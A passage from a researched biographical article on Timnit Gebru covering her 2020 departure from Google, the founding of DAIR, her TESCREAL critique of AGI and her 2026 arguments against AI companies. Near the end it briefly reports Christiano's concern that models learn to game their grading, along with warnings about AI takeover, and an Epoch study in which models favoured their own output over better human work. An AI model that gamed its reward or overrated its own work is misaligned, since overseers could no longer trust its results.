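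On 27 November, Gebru sent Kacholia a six-page reply asking how she could revise the paper. She titled it "Addressing Feedback from the Ether at Google" because she still did not know who had objected.

On 30 November, Kacholia asked for confirmation that Gebru would withdraw the paper or remove the names. Gebru, by then on a road trip, tweeted about "censorship and intimidation".

On 1 December, Gebru sent two emails. In the first, to Kacholia, she offered to take her name off the paper if Google explained who had reviewed it and how, and set up a more transparent process for future papers. Otherwise, she said, she would leave once she'd had time to settle her team.

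She sent the second email to Brain Women and Allies, an internal mailing list. Platformer's *The withering email that got an ethical AI researcher fired at Google* prints it in full. She complained that only about 14% of the organisation's hires that year were women, described her treatment over the paper as "silencing", and told colleagues to stop writing documents about diversity because "it doesn't make a difference". She suggested holding leaders accountable and looking for ways to put outside pressure on the company.

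**2 December.** That night, in Austin, Texas, one of her own staff messaged her: "You resigned??" She then found an email in her personal inbox. "The end of your employment should happen faster than your email reflects," Kacholia had written, adding that parts of the message to the mailing list were "inconsistent with the expectations of a Google manager". (The Los Angeles Times' *Google AI ethicist says she was fired after challenging company on diversity* (2020) names Dean as the sender, perhaps because Gebru tweeted that he had fired her.)

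### Resigned or fired?

Dean gave Google's version in an email to staff the next morning, which Platformer also prints.

| Point in dispute | Dean | Gebru |
|---|---|---|
| Review | The authors shared the paper a day before the deadline, when Google requires two weeks | Google had approved it, more than 30 researchers had received it for comment, and the press and policy staff knew of it before she wrote it |
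| Content | It ignored research on more efficient models and on reducing bias | Nobody would discuss the objections or let her answer them |
| Her conditions | She demanded the names of everyone consulted and their exact feedback | She wanted to know who had reviewed the paper and how, and a fairer process |
| The end | She resigned and Google accepted | Google fired her over the email to the mailing list |

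The two accounts of the review differ less than they appear to. Dean acknowledged in his email that someone at Google approved the paper for submission, but he complained that this happened too fast, before reviewers had responded. Hasty approval is a reason to review the paper late, but a poor reason to refuse to discuss the results.

Dean's criticism of the paper's content is harder to check. The published version cites work on smaller models and more efficient computing, but the authors were still revising it in January 2021, so we can't tell from it what the earlier draft left out. Dean was right to be suspicious of the energy figures, but his team's correction came out four months after Gebru had gone, so she could not have cited it. Missing citations are also a routine problem that authors normally fix in revision, and the conference's reviewers accepted the paper.

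The accounts that Gebru resigned and that she was fired both stem from her email to Kacholia. Data Center Dynamics noted at the time that the email was unpublished, so its terms are known from each side's description. The descriptions largely agree. Gebru told Bloomberg that she had said she would resign after a transition period if Google would not address her concerns, according to Fortune (2020). Dean wrote that she would "leave Google and work on an end date". Alabama Public Radio's *Ousted Black Google Researcher* uses the phrase "a last date".

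Google argues that Gebru set conditions, the company refused them, and she had therefore resigned. Gebru says she had only threatened to leave and the date was still open. Kacholia's email supports Gebru's account. In it, Kacholia moved the departure forward to that night and cited Gebru's conduct as a reason, which Google didn't need to do if it was only accepting a resignation. Gebru would probably have left before long, since Google did not intend to meet her terms. But Google decided that she would leave that day, so "fired" is more accurate than "resigned".

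Google's reasons are less clear. In an NPR report carried by Alabama Public Radio, Gebru said her theory was that managers had wanted her out "for a while" because she spoke up about the treatment of Black people and women. Others suspected that Google was protecting a profitable technology. One employee told Simonite that resistance grew as research got closer to search and advertising. Nicholas Carlini, another Google researcher, later complained that company lawyers had toned down a different paper on language models and removed references to Google's own technology. Against that suspicion, Kahn points out that OpenAI had itself published many of the same criticisms of GPT-3, its only commercial product. Simonite could not establish who had decided to block the paper. Google explained its secrecy by saying that managers feared Gebru would spread their feedback around the company.

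### Protest and Mitchell's dismissal

Signatories of an open letter supporting Gebru called her departure a "retaliatory firing". By the evening of 3 December, more than 200 Google employees and about as many outsiders had signed it, KUNC (2020) reported. By 9 December, it had more than 5,300 signatures, over 2,200 of them from employees, according to Kahn. The signatories wanted Dean and the others involved to explain the decision to the Ethical AI team and the public, and wanted Google Research to commit to academic freedom, Fortune reported.

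Sundar Pichai, Google's chief executive, promised on 9 December to review what had happened. He wrote to staff that Google had to "accept responsibility" for a prominent Black woman having left unhappily. Gebru replied that he was sorry for how it had played out but not for what Google had done to her, according to Columbia Journalism Review's *Google silences and then fires a Black artificial-intelligence expert* (2020). A week later her former team asked Pichai for an apology and her reinstatement. They also wanted Kacholia removed from their chain of command, according to Eidelson and Bergen's *Google workers escalate fight over ouster of top A.I. researcher* (2020).

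Mitchell criticised Google publicly and began collecting evidence. Sources inside the company told Simonite that she had written a script to search her work email for notes on incidents she considered discriminatory. In January 2021 Google locked her account. It told Fortune (2021) that someone had used an account to copy thousands of files and share them with outsiders. On 19 February it fired her for "multiple violations of our code of conduct", which it said included removing confidential documents. Her lawyers said Google had dismissed her for raising concerns about race and gender equity. Her script could explain the copying, but Google has not publicly identified the files, so outsiders cannot tell how serious the breach was.

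Google then put all its teams working on "responsible AI" under Marian Croak, a Black engineering executive who had earlier asked Gebru for a copy of the paper. Dean announced that the review of Gebru's departure was over and apologised that the company had not handled it "with more sensitivity". Simonite reports no published finding that the decision itself was wrong. Google would now consider progress on diversity in senior executives' performance reviews, which Gebru had in effect asked for in the email that Google held against her. It would also give researchers firmer guidance on its priorities. The review process for papers, which Gebru had wanted to open up, became stricter. A Google source said that papers on sensitive or commercial subjects would need more input from lawyers and product teams.

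Bengio left for Apple, and David Baker, a director who had spent 16 years at Google, resigned in protest. UW News' *Large computer language models carry environmental, social risks* (2021) records that the authors presented the paper on 10 March 2021, at a conference whose organisers had dropped Google as a sponsor. In May, Dean admitted that Google had taken a "reputational hit" among people interested in AI ethics. Soon afterwards, Google announced at its annual developer conference that language models would play a larger part in its search engine.

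## What has she built and argued since leaving Google?

Gebru launched DAIR on 2 December 2021, exactly a year after Google ended her employment. In the launch statement, DAIR's *Timnit Gebru Launches Independent AI Research Institute* (2021), she complained that people had come to see AI as superhuman and beyond their control, and said it "needs to be brought back down to earth".

### A small, scattered institute

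DAIR started with $3.7 million, according to Tech Brew's *Timnit Gebru debuts DAIR, an AI ethics group* (2021). In its launch statement, DAIR thanked the Ford Foundation, the MacArthur Foundation, the Kapor Center and the Open Society Foundations. SiliconANGLE (2021) also lists the Rockefeller Foundation, which announced its support separately in *Grants to Black in AI and DAIR*. DAIR at first operated as a project of the nonprofit Code for Science and Society and planned to become a separate organisation.

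The "Distributed" in DAIR's name means that its staff live in different places. DAIR says this lets researchers stay in the communities they study, in North America, Europe and Africa. It also spares them the visa refusals that Black in AI had struggled with. The institute aims to find beneficial uses for AI where it can, and to block the technology where it does more harm than good.

In November 2025 DAIR listed 24 people on its website: 13 staff and fellows, six students and interns, three university professors and two advisers. Some of the biographies look years old, so fewer people may have been working there. Alex Hanna, the director of research, is a sociologist. Several others came from outside research. Adrienne Williams delivered parcels for Amazon, Krystal Kauffman organises workers on Mechanical Turk, and Meron Estefanos is a radio journalist who has spent 17 years negotiating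 the release of kidnapped refugees. Asmelash Teka Hadgu, a part-time fellow, co-founded Lesan, a company that builds translation software for Amharic and Tigrinya.

The money DAIR launched with would have paid 13 people $95,000 a year for only three years, so it has almost certainly raised more since. DAIR had hoped to earn some income from consulting, but its website still describes services as a future possibility. Gebru was still its executive director in August 2026.

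### Townships from above

DAIR's first fellow, Raesetje Sefala, grew up in South Africa and studies what apartheid did to its towns. The apartheid government forced Black people to live in townships, usually on the edges of cities, and many of these are still poor and crowded. They are hard to study with official statistics because the census puts townships and wealthy suburbs in the same category, "formal residential".

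*Constructing a Visual Dataset to Study the Effects of Spatial Apartheid in South Africa* (Sefala, Gebru and colleagues, 2021) presents a dataset for separating them. The dataset contains 6,768 high-resolution satellite images from all nine provinces, taken between 2006 and 2017. Every pixel has one of four labels: wealthy area, non-wealthy area, non-residential area or vacant land.

Labelling that many images by hand would have been far too expensive, since datasets a seventh of the size had cost more than $1 million, according to the paper. Sefala and her colleagues instead combined the images with existing maps that outline how people use each piece of land and an existing list of building coordinates. Once these line up with an image, an outline can supply the label for all the pixels inside it. The team repeated this several times, correcting the labels as they went.

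Researchers can use the labelled images to train a neural network that classifies every pixel of a new image, then compare the same place in different years. Each pixel covers a fixed area of ground, so counting pixels measures land. One useful figure is:

share of new building that is wealthy = vacant pixels that became wealthy ÷ vacant pixels that became built-up

When DAIR launched, Wired reported on an early analysis of a densely populated area once reserved for non-white people, where many poor people still lived. Most of the vacant land developed there between 2011 and 2017 had become wealthy neighbourhoods.

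That finding is striking, but it covers only one area, and labeling errors can distort comparisons over time. If the labels are 95% accurate in each of two years and the errors are independent, the chance that a pixel is wrong in at least one year is 1 − 0.95², or nearly 10%. Real changes over six years may affect less land than that, so a careful study would have to check the changed pixels by hand. The images also show what kind of housing was built, but not who moved in or why the land was sold. Still, the dataset cost little to make and lets planners see a division that the census doesn't show.

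### The people who label the data

The Data Workers' Inquiry, launched in 2024, is about the people who label images, moderate posts and grade chatbot answers, often for low pay. The inquiry's *The Team* page describes it as a joint project of DAIR, the Weizenbaum Institute and the Technical University of Berlin, led by the sociologist Milagros Miceli. Fifteen current and former data workers, from countries including Kenya, Venezuela and Syria, investigated their own workplaces and published the results as essays, films, podcasts and comics. Accounts like these are good evidence that a practice exists, but they don't reliably show how common it is, since the participants were not a random sample. Gebru's own doctoral research had relied on such workers, through Mechanical Turk.

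### Who should pay for research?

Gebru argues that research money should not come from corporations or the military. She made the case in a December 2021 Guardian article, *For truly ethical AI, its research must be independent from big tech*. The military funded much early AI research and large technology companies fund much of it now, and in her view researchers end up working on the questions that interest their funders. The same companies also fund universities and nonprofits, so the people who should be checking the companies depend on their money. She wants governments to fund communities to build technology that they need. The Next Web's *Can Timnit Gebru’s new lab challenge big tech’s control over AI research?* (2021) quotes her making a similar complaint about the incentives in "industry and elite academic institutions".

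Her time at Google is an obvious example in favour of independence. But outsiders lack the access that her framework for internal audits depended on. Foundations have interests too, and the Kapor Center's money came from the software industry. However, DAIR's funders do not sell AI models, which removes the particular conflict of interest that Gebru faced at Google.

### Why she opposes AGI

AGI, or artificial general intelligence, usually means a system able to do most intellectual work that people can do. *The TESCREAL Bundle* (Gebru and Torres, 2024), written with the philosopher Émile Torres, contains Gebru's fullest argument against trying to build AGI. Much of the argument draws on engineering, the field in which Gebru began her career as a circuit designer. Engineers test a product against a specification of what it must do and under what conditions. A system meant to do everything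 has no such limits, so nobody can say which tests would be enough. Gebru and Torres conclude that developers cannot properly test AGI for safety and should build systems for defined tasks instead.

Developers of software that translates medical leaflets into Tigrinya can test it by collecting typical leaflets, asking fluent speakers to mark the translation errors and setting a maximum rate for dangerous errors. They can also tell hospitals not to use it for anything else. A general chatbot may translate the same leaflets, but passing that test shows little about the quality of its legal advice.

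One reply is that a hospital can run the same test on a general model before using it for leaflets. That works, and it weakens the case for banning general models from such jobs, but it doesn't show that the model is safe for the millions of people who use it for other things. Narrow systems can also fail, as the face-analysis products in Gender Shades did on darker-skinned women, although having a single defined task made the failure easy to measure.

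### TESCREAL

Gebru and Torres then ask why so many people want to build AGI if they cannot test it. Their answer is a set of beliefs that they call TESCREAL, after seven movements:

- **Transhumanism:** people should use technology to enhance their bodies and minds.
- **Extropianism:** an optimistic, largely libertarian form of transhumanism from the 1980s and 1990s.
- **Singularitarianism:** a sudden leap in machine intelligence is coming, and people should prepare for it.
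- **Cosmism:** here, a modern version that hopes to spread intelligence through space and merge people with machines.
- **Rationalism:** an online community devoted to better reasoning, much of which worries about AI.
- **Effective altruism:** people should use evidence to do as much good as possible.
- **Longtermism:** influencing the far future is a key moral priority.

Gebru and Torres trace these movements back to eugenics, the attempt to improve the human population by controlling who has children. Julian Huxley, the biologist who popularised the word "transhumanism", was also president of the British Eugenics Society. Decades later Nick Bostrom, a philosopher who influenced several of the movements, listed "dysgenic" pressures as an existential risk, meaning that less intelligent people might have more children. Gebru and Torres argue that the eugenicists' habit of ranking people by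 intelligence survived in these circles. They also point to shared members and donors, and to money from those donors that helped start leading AI companies. They argue that people who dream of a vast future utopia can come to see harm to people alive today as minor by comparison.

Critics reply that people who use the acronym lump together movements that disagree, then blame all of them for the worst things any member has said. Ozy Brennan makes this case in *The "TESCREAL" Bungle* (2024), and James Hughes and Eli Sennesh make a related one in *Conspiracy Theories, Left Futurism, and the Attack on TESCREAL* (2023). The disagreements are large. Many effective altruists spend their money on malaria nets and have little to do with AGI, while Eliezer Yudkowsky, the best-known rationalist, wants governments to stop companies from building AGI. A belief also isn't false or racist just because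 a eugenicist once held a similar one.

Gebru and Torres can answer that people who fear AGI and people who long for it often both assume it will decide humanity's future, and that they have moved in the same circles. That is fair as intellectual history, but it doesn't establish that eugenics motivates the field today, since an engineer may work on AGI for the salary, out of scientific interest, or to cure diseases. The history of transhumanism supports their thesis much better than effective altruism does. Their argument about testing doesn't depend on the history.

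### "Faulty, unreliable systems"

By 2026, warnings about superintelligence were common in political debate, and Gebru was arguing against them in interviews. In Democracy Now!'s *Deep Unlearning* (2026), broadcast in August, she mostly repeated an older criticism, that training data from the internet "represents hegemonic views". By the autumn she was criticising the companies more sharply. Democracy Now!'s *The Real Existential Risk Is AI CEOs Avoiding Oversight* (2026) reports her saying on 1 October that Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei, who run SpaceX, OpenAI and Anthropic, should be discussing "faulty, unreliable systems" but instead market them as "all-knowing, superpowerful, superintelligent".

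She called talk of existential risk a route to regulatory capture, which is when an industry gains control of the rules meant to restrain it. She argued that existing laws could already hold companies liable for harm, and that the companies would rather police themselves. *The Real Existential Risk Is AI Company CEOs* (Goodman, 2026) recounts that technology executives had signed voluntary safety standards at the White House two days before she said this.

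She developed the point in November on a sympathetic host's podcast, *The REAL danger of AI (w/Timnit Gebru)* (Duran, 2026). She said the warnings carry a coded message that AI will bring utopia if "we, the good guys" control it and an apocalypse if anyone else does. She linked the rhetoric to defence contracts and to the planned stock market listings of OpenAI and Anthropic. She then added that the companies were now using it as an excuse not to list, which makes her explanation difficult to test because it covers both listing and not listing.

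Whether the systems are as poor as she suggests depends on the task. In October 2026 OpenAI's AI refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a central assumption about how long computers need to solve certain logic problems. Lance Fortnow, a complexity theorist, noted in *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) that a computer had checked the proof. On 2 December, Anthropic posted a paper in which its model Claude settled the invariant subspace problem, a decades-old question about operators on infinite-dimensional spaces. *Has an artificial intelligence solved the invariant subspace problem?* (2026), on the blog Matemáticas y sus fronteras, reports that a formal version of the proof also passed computer checks. These checks make it hard to dismiss the results as marketing or as a lucky imitation of understanding.

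They are compatible with unreliability, though. A proof checker rejects every wrong attempt, so a model needs to succeed only once. If each attempt had a 1% chance and the attempts were independent, the chance of at least one success in 300 would be:

1 − 0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 95%

An office worker who was right 1% of the time would be useless, because most work has no automatic checker. (The 1% is invented, and the real systems may do much better.)

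Evidence from ordinary professional work supports Gebru's view more. The research group Epoch AI tested six recent models on tasks from its own work and graded the results by hand against the standard it expects of its employees. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (2026) found that none of them met that standard on any task. Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82% and GPT-6.2 Astra 65%. The models tended to stick with their first attempt, and preferred their own output to better work by people. These are serious faults in a product sold as superintelligent. But two Claude models matched a contractor at analysing a data centre, and a system that scores 82% against a research group's own standard is hardly useless.

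Marketing also doesn't explain all of the fear about AI. Forbes Australia's *'Sock puppets'* (2026) reports on lectures in Toronto that November, where Paul Christiano, who helped invent the method of training AI on human feedback, warned of "a high risk of an AI takeover" within three years. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, said at the same event that nobody knows how to keep a superintelligence under control. Hinton had left Google in 2023 to speak freely about the dangers, so he was unlikely to be promoting its products.

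Gebru could attribute Christiano's fears to ideology, since he has long been close to the effective altruists, but that explanation fits Hinton poorly. She also told Duran that when she asked Musk in 2015 why he worried about AI more than climate change, he replied that only AI could kill every human. Musk had no chatbot to sell at the time, so her own story is awkward for her argument. Companies may well exploit this fear, but many of the people who voice it are sincere, though they could still be wrong.

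Christiano's reasons are closer to Gebru's than either side usually admits. He worries that training rewards models for high scores, and that they are learning to game the grading instead of helping people. This fault makes a system unreliable, but he and Gebru disagree about how capable a faulty system can become.

### Honours

The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, honoured Gebru while she was at Google. Her other major honours came after she left.

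| Year | Honour | Awarding body | What it recognised |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | Pioneer Award | EFF | Research on race and gender bias in face analysis, shared with Buolamwini and Raji |
| 2021 | World's 50 Greatest Leaders | Fortune | Leadership |
| 2021 | Nature's 10 | Nature | People who shaped science that year |
| 2022 | Time 100 | Time | The year's most influential people |
| 2023 | Great Immigrants | Carnegie Corporation of New York | Contributions by naturalised US citizens |
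| 2023 | 100 Women | BBC | Inspiring and influential women |
| 2025 | Miles Conrad Award | National Information Standards Organization (NISO) | Lifetime achievement in the information community |
| 2026 | Right Livelihood Award | Right Livelihood | Challenging concentrated power in AI, and technology "rooted in justice, lived experience and human agency" |

Most of these honours recognise influence, and only the EFF's was for a specific line of research. The most prestigious is probably the Right Livelihood Award, often called the "Alternative Nobel". Gebru shared the 2026 award with a Pakistani lawyer, a movement of rural women in southern Africa and a Georgian lawyers' association. Right Livelihood's *2026 Award Presentation* (2026) scheduled the ceremony for 7 p.m. on 1 December at Södra Teatern in Stockholm. Público's *El Nobel Alternativo reivindica la labor de los activistas* (2026)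 carried a news agency report on the award about four hours later, so the ceremony evidently went ahead.

### Deep Unlearning

Gebru has also finished a book, which she first announced as "The View from Somewhere", a mixture of memoir and manifesto. It is now called "Deep Unlearning: The Rise of AI and the Radicalization of a Tech Idealist", and Verso lists its publication date as 2 March 2027.
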